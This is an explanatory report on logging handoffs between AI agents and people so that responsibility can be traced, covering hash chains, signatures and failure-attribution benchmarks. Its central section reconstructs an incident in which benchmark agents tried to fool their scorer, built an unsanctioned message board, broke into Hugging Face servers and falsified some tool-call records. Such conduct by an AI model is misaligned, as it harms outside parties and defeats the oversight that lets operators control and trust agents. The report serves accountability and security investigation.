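# Recording handoffs between AI agents, and between agents and people, so that responsibility can be traced

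## What a handoff is and what a record of it must show

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, takes in the result and plans again. The model produces only text. Ordinary code around it, called the *harness*, assembles its prompts, turns its output into tool calls and usually writes the log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats the harness as part of the agent because the model cannot act without it.

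Organisations now spread a single job over several agents. An *orchestrator* divides the job and assigns the parts to *sub-agents*, a person approves the risky steps, and outside systems such as banks and mail servers carry out the resulting actions. A *handoff* is a transfer of control, data or a task between any of these agents, people or systems, and a *handoff record* is the stored account of one handoff. The handoffs that lead from a person's request to the final action form a *delegation chain*. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for.

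Handoffs caused problems long before AI agents existed. According to *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), the handover of an ongoing task is one of the points where critical errors most often occur in high-stakes work. Whoever takes over has to reconstruct the state of the task from the other party's report, which is always incomplete. Clinicians who review handoff summaries drafted by language models still find omissions and mistakes.

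### Control, tasks and data

Software documentation often uses the word "handoff" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it only when control moves, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent that is then responsible for the reply. If a manager agent stays in charge and calls a specialist for a bounded job, such as a summary, OpenAI calls this using an agent as a tool. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction between a command that lets the new agent continue directly with the user and one that delegates a sub-task and collects the result.

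Delegating a task and transferring control are both handoffs in the broad sense, but they leave different evidence. A delegator receives the result and has a chance to check it. After a transfer of control, nothing has to come back, and the first agent may have no record of how the job ended.

Agents can also pass data to each other without sending a message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A log of messages alone would have missed the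 handoffs that misled these agents, because they happened through a shared folder.

How much an investigator should worry about a handoff depends partly on what still has to happen after it. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) sorts handoffs on this basis. A model may supply candidates or evidence and leave the choice to another component, supply a configuration or policy that other software still has to check and install, or pass an intended action straight to a program that can execute it. For example, an optimiser might still reject a bad candidate schedule, but only the bank could stop a bad transfer order.

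The parties to a handoff also vary. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish people delegating to agents, agents delegating to other agents, and agents delegating to people. Handoffs can also go to outside systems, such as banks. They mainly argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. They want stricter controls on irreversible acts, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider.

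### A $48,000 invoice

Suppose a finance manager tells an orchestrator to pay a supplier's invoice for $48,000. If the supplier's bank details have changed, someone must confirm the new ones by telephone before any money is sent. The orchestrator asks a sub-agent to read the supplier's email and passes this rule along. The email is actually from a fraudster, who has attached the genuine invoice and given a new account number. The sub-agent writes a summary that includes the invoice number, the sum and the account but leaves out the rule. A payment agent prepares the transfer from the summary and shows the manager a short message with the supplier's name and the sum. The manager clicks "approve", and the bank sends the money to the fraudster's account.

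The story contains six handoffs:

| | From | To | What passes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance manager | Orchestrator | The task, with the telephone rule | A report that the payment went out |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Sub-agent | The task of reading the email, with the rule | Nothing; the sub-agent passes the job on |
| 3 | Supplier's mailbox | Sub-agent | The invoice and a new account number | Nothing |
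| 4 | Sub-agent | Payment agent | Control of the job, with a summary that lacks the rule | Nothing |
| 5 | Payment agent | Finance manager | A request for approval: name and sum | "Approve" |
| 6 | Payment agent | Bank | A transfer order | "Accepted", with a reference number |

When the real supplier asks where its money is, the company opens the payment agent's log:

```
09:41:07  task      pay invoice 3318, $48,000.00, account ending 9035
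09:41:09  check     sum equals invoice total: yes
09:41:10  check     sum within payment limit: yes
09:41:12  approval  request to finance manager
09:46:30  approval  finance manager: approve
09:46:31  bank      transfer order, $48,000.00, account ending 9035
09:46:33  bank      accepted, reference 77120
```

Every line of the log is true. The payment agent checked the sum, waited for a person and paid the account it had. But the log would be identical if the orchestrator had dropped the rule or if the manager had never stated it, so a reader cannot tell from it where the fault lay.

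The sub-agent's slip is plausible. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that summarising a requirement at a handoff repeatedly weakened it into a caveat that the next agent could set aside.

### What an investigator has to establish

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability makes this possible, and means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence.

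The company in the example wants accountability. Whether it gets any depends on what its systems wrote down that morning, and for each of the six handoffs an investigator would ask:

1. Who passed the work, and to whom?
2. What exactly did the sender pass?
3. What did the receiver get?
4. Under what authority did each side act?
5. What came back?
6. Is the record itself trustworthy?

An orchestrator can start many copies of the same agent, so the model name or agent type isn't enough to identify which copy acted. Reid and colleagues ask for a persistent identifier for each running instance. They also split attribution into two problems. Causal attribution means finding the agent and the step that produced the outcome. Principal attribution means tying that agent to a person or organisation that is responsible for it. This can fail even when the cause is clear, for example when several principals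 share one service account, or when an agent serves many users and nobody logs which user each task belonged to.

What the receiver gets can differ from what the sender passed, because the software between two agents can alter it. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent in OpenAI's toolkit sees the whole previous conversation by default, but a developer can attach an input filter, a function that rewrites the history first. One ready-made filter removes all the tool calls, so a copy of the sender's history would contain material that the receiver never had.

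The record must also include what was handed over, but many logs show only that a handoff took place. Nian and colleagues measure these separately. Their "action coverage rate" is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and "record fidelity" is the average share of the needed fields recorded for those actions. A log that notes each database call but omits the query and the answer scores 1 for coverage and close to 0 for fidelity.

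*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a handoff record for engineering work with ten fields: the producer, the consumer's role, the task, the context, the artifacts, the obligations, the change made, the evidence, the decisions and the unresolved items. The entries refer to stored objects that nobody can alter, so a message cannot change the facts it refers to. In the invoice case, the telephone rule would be listed under obligations, and the call under unresolved items until somebody made it. If the rule appeared in the record of handoff 2 but the obligations field was empty in the record of handoff 4, an investigator would know where the rule went missing.

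An agent can pass on a request without having the authority to make it. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permission on behalf of another agent that lacks it, because it assumes the request has been approved. Language models are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. The payment agent was allowed to order transfers, but the summary did not show whether this transfer was legitimate. The manager's approval gave a kind of authority, but only for what the manager saw. If the record includes the manager's click but not what was on the screen, it will look as though the manager accepted the new account.

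A single missing field can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check against a log, and allow three verdicts: complied, violated, or undecidable. They prove that if a rule needs a certain field, and none of the entries that bear on the rule contain it, the verdict is undecidable however many events the log contains. To check the telephone rule, an auditor needs the account on file, the account paid and the result of the call. The payment agent's log has only the account paid. The auditor cannot conclude that the rule was violated either, because a call may be missing from the log because nobody rang the supplier or because nobody logged the call.

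What an agent reports back can differ from what actually happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by announcing a booking, when what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the bank's "accepted" confirms that the bank took the order but doesn't show who owns account 9035. A useful record of handoff 6 therefore needs the bank's own answer and, later, an independent check of where the money went.

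Even with good answers to all of these questions, an investigator may not find a single culprit. Reid and colleagues list three ways causal attribution fails: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two. In the third case, they conclude that one can only attribute the outcome to the participating agents together. They advise organisations to assign responsibility to roles in advance. The invoice case is arguably a mixture, because the sub-agent dropped the rule but someone also designed an approval screen that didn't show the account number.

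When reading such a record, it helps to distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on the subject, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a false item can cause an action without supporting it, as the fraudster's email caused the payment. They also found that few of the systems they covered had any reported protection against tampering with their traces, the subject of the investigator's sixth question.

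### Traces, hash chains and signatures

Most agent logs follow a pattern from ordinary web software. A *trace* is the log of one run across all the components that took part, and a *span* is one timed step in it. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the documentation of a widely used open standard, explains the structure with three spans that share a trace ID. The first has no parent, which marks it as the root, and the other two have the first span's ID as their parent ID. A program can use these fields to rebuild the tree of which component called which, even if the steps ran in different data centres.

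In the invoice case, the manager's request would be the root span and the transfer order a span several levels down. This works only if each handoff includes the trace ID. If the payment agent starts a new trace, its spans form a separate tree, and the delegation chain breaks at handoff 4 unless someone has recorded a link between the two traces. Nian and colleagues observe that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the dependencies even when the tree is unbroken.

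Anyone with write access to an ordinary log can edit it afterwards. Protection against this starts with a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. NIST, the US standards agency, calls its approved hash functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash, or find a message that matches a given hash. Any change to a message will almost certainly change its hash.

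A *hash chain* ties the entries of a log together by putting each fingerprint into the calculation of the next:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value, say 0000. With three entries from the invoice case, and invented fingerprints of four characters instead of the usual 64, the log looks like this:

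| i | Entry rᵢ | Fingerprint hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator to sub-agent: read the email; telephone rule applies | H(r₁ ‖ 0000) = 7c1e |
| 2 | Sub-agent to payment agent: summary | H(r₂ ‖ 7c1e) = b904 |
| 3 | Payment agent to bank: transfer order | H(r₃ ‖ b904) = 2fa6 |

Suppose someone later deletes the telephone rule from entry 1 to make it look as if the orchestrator never passed it on. The altered entry's fingerprint is e35d, which does not match the stored 7c1e. If the forger replaces 7c1e with e35d, the next fingerprint, b904, no longer matches, because it was calculated partly from 7c1e. To hide the deletion, the forger has to recompute every fingerprint to the end of the log.

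A person who controls the whole log can do that in moments. To guard against this, a copy of the latest fingerprint should be kept somewhere the log keeper cannot reach. If an outside party holds 2fa6, they can detect the forgery because the rewritten chain will end in a different value. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, provides a function that returns the newest fingerprint for this purpose. Its checking routine reports the first break in the chain and whether a missing or altered entry caused it. Logs like this are *tamper-evident*, which means that others can detect alterations even though the log cannot prevent them.

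Checking a chain requires going through it from the start, which is slow for a long log and awkward if most of the entries are confidential. A *Merkle tree* arranges the fingerprints in pairs instead. For a log of four entries, its keeper hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, then computes H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d), and hashes those two together to get the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the keeper discloses that entry, d and H(a ‖ b). Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with a published copy, without seeing the other three entries. Each time the log doubles in size, a proof needs one more fingerprint, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20.

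*Right to History* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to the actions of agents, cites a result of Crosby and Wallach that a 3-kilobyte proof is enough for a log of 80 million events. A log can also combine chains and trees. *Mandato* (2026) chains each decision of an agent system to the one before and periodically seals the Merkle root of a batch with a timestamp. Neither technique is new. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashing back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps, and web browsers already depend on public Merkle-tree logs of the certificates that identify websites.

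None of this identifies who wrote an entry, but a *digital signature* does. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use a signature as evidence before a third party, because the signer cannot easily disown it later. If the sub-agent and the payment agent belonged to different companies that were in a dispute, a signed copy of the summary would stop the sub-agent's company from claiming that it had sent the rule.

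Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log at four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. These protections cover only entries that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that an event nobody logged leaves every fingerprint and signature valid. The delay that signed logging adds is a weaker objection to it. In tests of their own tool, Aegis, Nian and colleagues found that checking a tool call against policy and writing a signed, hash-chained entry took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The entries identified the agent that made the call and its session, but captured only part of the delegation chain above the agent.

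## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: reconstructing who passed what to whom

In July 2026 OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to isolate them from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 left messages for each other in Artifactory, the internal store that supplied their software packages. They asked for help, shared files and assigned each other work. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

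Many of the agents had received tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The delegation chain ran through several organisations. It began in OpenAI's research environment and passed through a server that somebody else had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. The agents also stored files in a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". No single party had the whole record:

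| Record | Who had it | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and API logs | Hugging Face | Actions on Hugging Face's own machines | Who ran the agents, and why |
| Logs on the rented server, or "sandbox" | A Modal customer, until Hugging Face retrieved some of them | Commands that agents ran from there | The messages that led to the commands |
| Message board | OpenAI | Messages and files | Verified authors, and any list of readers |
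| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's reasoning and actions | Times of individual actions, and some lost stretches |

### What Hugging Face could work out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system acting through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. From an action log of more than 17,000 events, the company could list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and it did not name an owner.

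A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary at length. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of this work started from logs that the agents had left on the rented sandbox, which Hugging Face retrieved while it was fighting off the intrusion. It matched the entries to commands, then correlated them with its own records from the servers that process datasets. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face deciphered most of these with an open-weight model on its own machines, after the safety filters of commercial models had blocked the attack material.

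The outside log mattered a great deal because Hugging Face's own server logs could have contained few of the early actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, so about 4,900 of the actions, or 28%, came before the agents had got anything out of those servers.

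Even with both logs, Hugging Face got part of the story wrong. In its timeline, it referred to a single attacker, "the agent", and inferred that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which had the agents' reasoning, counted hundreds of attackers and found more mixed motives. It had a model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for roughly 30. METR could not have produced these labels from a log of commands alone, and it did not have time to check them closely.

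### Nine days to find the owner

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, but nobody there had yet linked the alert to Hugging Face.

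OpenAI learned on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents, nine days after the first command and four days after the public disclosure. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

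In the previous section's terms, this was a failure of principal attribution. A shared trace ID would have made the match easy, but agents that are breaking in have no reason to send one, so the two companies had to rely on strings that happened to appear on both sides. The question of liability came up soon after the match, and Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law.

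People at OpenAI had seen the message board weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals or failed to act on them. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier version of the board. On 27 June, responders traced a suspicious network scan to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through Artifactory, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the old messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Responders had identified the message exchange in June, so this was partly a failed handoff between people.

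### Matching messages to agents

Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, working from two records. The first was a dump of the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board. It held about 1.2 million entries in the agents' own message format, most of them fragments of larger files. The entries reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

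To reconstruct a handoff, METR had to find the action that wrote a message in one transcript and the action that read it in another. The dump showed what agents had posted and the names they had chosen, but anyone could post under any name, and it did not show who had read a message. A transcript could show both writing and reading, but only from one agent's side.

METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do this at scale. Transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so METR split them into windows. In each window, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A read counted only if the agent then did something with the message. METR matched the two lists, and the model scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much it had changed the reader's behaviour. This comes close to answering the third question an investigator would ask about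 a handoff, which is what the receiver actually got. The result was a rough count of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, which METR considers an overcount because it included some failed attempts to post.

The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly on the board, and METR's investigators, working from an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, mistook it for a stage of some large project. On their third visit, with far more transcripts, they learned that it was the name of a central agent. The agent that had started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. When a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget appeared, PHASEONE10841 sent it a dossier of its findings. The newcomer, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of the name, then took over much of the organising.

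PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 49%. Even at 15%, an agent that nobody had appointed would have been indirectly directing a good part of the group.

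For the attack itself, METR could reconstruct much of the chain:

1. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and posted to the board about it.
2. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them.
3. Early on 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to return data it should have kept private. An agent called CURRENT reproduced the result and posted it.
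4. An agent called MARB051 posted an alert and set up a place on the board for the work. Hundreds of agents joined over the following hours.
5. That afternoon JAN183411 ran the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's coordinators.

An investigator with only the last agent's log would have started and finished at step 5.

The evidence for some handoffs is weaker than for others. METR thinks MARB051 assigned 38148c to look for credentials, but its evidence is one line of reasoning in which 38148c notes that it must report to "MARB". The METR and OpenAI reports also differ on what 38148c passed on. METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14, although both put the discovery at about 09:40. Neither report explains the difference.

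Only 25 of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The others seem to have read the board and joined in. An investigator who recorded only transfers of tasks would have missed the handoffs that drew in most of the attackers, because those handoffs passed on information.

The agents also had trouble with unverified names. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Several agents then started signing their messages. By the end of the day 19 had published public keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages among the roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board. A signature tied a message to a key but could not show which of OpenAI's runs held that key. METR also found at least one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

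### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. This is a serious gap in a handoff record, because a message can only have caused an action that came after it.

METR worked around it by looking for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in the reply from a web server. It then spaced the other actions evenly between these fixed points. If entries k₀ and k₁ of a transcript have known times t₀ and t₁, the estimate for an entry k between them is:

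t = t₀ + (t₁ − t₀) × (k − k₀) / (k₁ − k₀)

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way along, so its estimated time is 10:10. The method assumes that every entry took the same amount of time, so a single slow command can make the estimate wrong.

OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could test its estimates. The ten fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten interpolated times to within a few minutes. Twenty cases is a small sample, but METR also ran a much larger test. It hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. The worst was about nine hours off. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the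 estimates are best where they do. METR warns that times near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours.

This is good enough to establish the broad course of events, but not always to establish who had an idea first. In one case, METR found three agents that seemed to have used a technique before the agent that announced it to the board. They may have discovered it independently, or the timestamps may be wrong.

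### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

METR estimated coverage by randomly sampling 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended by then or part of it was missing. It could not identify an author for the remaining message.

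From this, METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is imprecise, since by the standard calculation 93 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share between 86% and 97%. Still, few investigations of agent logs have any such figure. METR could estimate how much the transcripts missed only because two systems had separately recorded the same handoffs.

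The same test had exposed a much larger gap earlier. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. METR took 15 messages about the attack and could match only three of them to their authors in that set. A later search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages and put the coverage at roughly 30%. Searching for signs of the intrusion had missed most of the agents that contributed to it. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every agent that had accessed the message board, where the handoffs happened, during the relevant week. This produced the nearly complete set.

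### What remained uncertain

Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity. Sometimes the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, was reset to an earlier state, which erased the record of recent events. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of activity. One agent found messages on the board under its own name and noted in its reasoning that it had no memory of sending them. The reset had erased them from its memory and its transcript, but they remained on the board.

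Other transcripts stop early for no known reason. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the remaining coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but could not establish what happened.

The agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through Artifactory. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Some agents exchanged files outside Artifactory, on an external service or through datasets on Hugging Face itself. METR's scans suggest that these exchanges were a small minority of the traffic, but the test with 100 messages cannot confirm this because METR drew all of them from the main board.

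OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the last events METR studied. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, which probably let them edit or delete messages. METR saw agents try to do this during the period it examined, but saw none succeed. It had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, and could say only that significant alteration was unlikely. If someone had stored a fingerprint of the board outside Artifactory on 13 July, investigators could have compared it with the later copy.

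About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but notes that successful falsification might leave no evidence.

METR's own analysis also depended on handoffs between agents. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large trees of agents and sub-agents. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. These helpers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. One helper judged an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's private code less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it. This misread the record, because the board had no authority to approve anything.

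OpenAI chose the period and the data that METR reviewed, and could redact non-public information, though METR says it left out nothing important to its conclusions without a note. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of Artifactory on 6 July.

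### A disputed sentence about the logs

OpenAI's report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found falsified tool calls in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which appears to contradict that statement.

The reports don't quite establish that. OpenAI was writing about what its graders and monitors see, and neither report says whether the monitors read the same transcripts that METR received. The sentence also comes from a general discussion of how models cheat in training and evaluations, so it may concern different attempts. METR understands that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym never had a grader that read transcripts, so there was none to mislead, but guesses that such a grader would have used transcripts like those METR studied. OpenAI's claim may therefore be true of some narrower set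 of logs. It does not show that the transcripts accurately record what the agents did, and METR's evidence shows that in places they do not. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

METR concedes that neither company nor investigator can prove that the transcripts are complete, that nobody changed the board, or that every recorded command is the one that ran. The reconstruction is still useful because the comparison of transcripts with the board and the tests of the timestamps have measured error rates. These checks support conclusions about what 700 agents did over several days much better than conclusions about a single disputed command. For a single command, an investigator would want a record made outside the harness, by something the agents could not reach.

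### Handoffs that nobody designed

OpenAI trains its models to use an official collaboration tool, through which an agent can start sub-agents and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes that some models generalized from this training and learned to improvise channels even when the tool was switched off. In the ExploitGym runs, agents were not supposed to pass anything to each other, so a complete log of the handoffs OpenAI had designed would have been empty. It would have missed the more than 70,000 messages and files that went through the package store.

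As in the AI Village, the handoffs went through a resource that many agents could read from and write to. A record of such handoffs has to log each read and write on the shared resource and identify the running agent that made it. Until the rebuild in early July, many workloads in OpenAI's set-up shared the same Artifactory credential, so the credential did not show which agent was using it.

Someone could have noticed that something was wrong without understanding the messages. Besides the 1.2 million message entries, the dump contained nearly 19 million others. On first inspection, METR thought fewer than 5% of those looked like the result of ordinary package downloads.

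OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a trigger for escalation. Such an alert would help to stop a run, but an investigator would still need a record of the agents' reads and writes to find out who had passed what to whom. Even a full Artifactory log would not have been enough to trace the files that agents exchanged on other companies' services, because those records belonged to outsiders, as did the sandbox logs that Hugging Face used to build its timeline.

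## What a log of the last agent misses: failure-attribution tests and the state-transfer experiment

In the invoice case, two different histories can leave exactly the same log at the last agent, which matters when assigning blame. In version A, the sub-agent drops the telephone rule, as before. In version B, the manager just tells the orchestrator to pay the invoice. No agent ever receives a telephone rule, and the sub-agent writes the same summary as in version A.

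| | Version A: the sub-agent drops the rule | Version B: the manager never gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff 1, manager to orchestrator | Pay invoice 3318; if the bank details have changed, ring the supplier first | Pay invoice 3318 |
| Handoff 2, orchestrator to sub-agent | Read the email; telephone rule applies | Read the email |
| Handoff 4, sub-agent to payment agent | Invoice 3318, $48,000, account ending 9035 | Invoice 3318, $48,000, account ending 9035 |
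| Payment agent's log | Seven true lines | The same seven lines |
| Where the fault lies | With the sub-agent and whoever runs it | With the manager, or with a company that never built the rule into its software |

Any method of assigning blame takes a log and returns a name. Versions A and B leave identical logs, so the method returns the same name for both. Because the culprits differ, it must be wrong in at least one. If the two versions are equally common, no method can be right more than half the time. If k equally common histories, each with a different culprit, could have produced the log, the limit is 1/k. A better model cannot raise that limit, and neither can a signature, because all seven lines are true in both versions.

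Adding the sub-agent's summary to the evidence would not help, since the summary is also the same in each history. The histories differ only at handoffs 1 and 2, so the company needs a record from one of those.

Even a log of everything the agents wrote can fail to show what a sub-agent was given. In a version C, the orchestrator passes the rule on, but the harness cuts it out when shortening the sub-agent's prompt to save space. The agents' messages are then the same as in version A. Only a record of the prompt that reached the sub-agent would show that it never had the rule.

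Nian and colleagues describe a similar gap. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which picks a third-party add-on that fetches sensitive data, and the log contains only B's call. An investigator can see that B made the call but not who started the task or how B came to use the add-on. For cases like these, the guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the verdict "unresolved". It also advises checking the test environment before blaming an agent, because a broken dependency or a wrong permission can make a correct action look like a mistake.

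Most real logs contain at least some hints about what happened earlier. Researchers have measured how far those hints go.

### Finding the faulty step

*Failure attribution* is the usual research term for causal attribution, the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. An algorithm had assembled most of these systems, each for a single question.

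They define the answer through a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The run τ′ is τ with agent i's mistake at step t replaced by a correct action and the later steps changed accordingly. The mistake is a *decisive error* if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If a run contains several, the earliest one counts. In version A of the invoice case, the manager's approval might qualify, because a refusal would have saved the money. But the sub-agent's summary came earlier, so the benchmark's answer would be the sub-agent.

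Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model read the logs. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the exact step.

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Its method has a model work out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, mark the suspicious ones, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. In one example, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooks *Demon Slayer* in the table, and at step 19 the system repeats the error by giving a count of five films instead of six.

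*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses handoffs directly. Its method works backwards from the final result, linking each step to the most recent earlier step in which another agent assigned work to the agent taking it, and to steps that share an unusual number, name or phrase. A model then judges only the steps found this way, with a brief overview of the rest. The method found the exact step in 46.7% of the Who&When failures, using about 7,000 tokens per failure, compared with 141,000 for the rival method that used the most. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the result was 46.2%. Deng's tests used different models, so the scores can't be used to rank the two methods.

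Luo and colleagues also compared their selection, which follows handoffs, with taking the same number of steps from the end of the log. On the multi-agent runs of LongRCA, a benchmark of much longer runs, their selection captured the decisive step 26.7% more often. This is fairly direct evidence that the end of a log is a poor place to look for that step. But the longer runs, which averaged 156 steps, were hard for every method, and Luo and colleagues found the exact step in only 23.6% of them.

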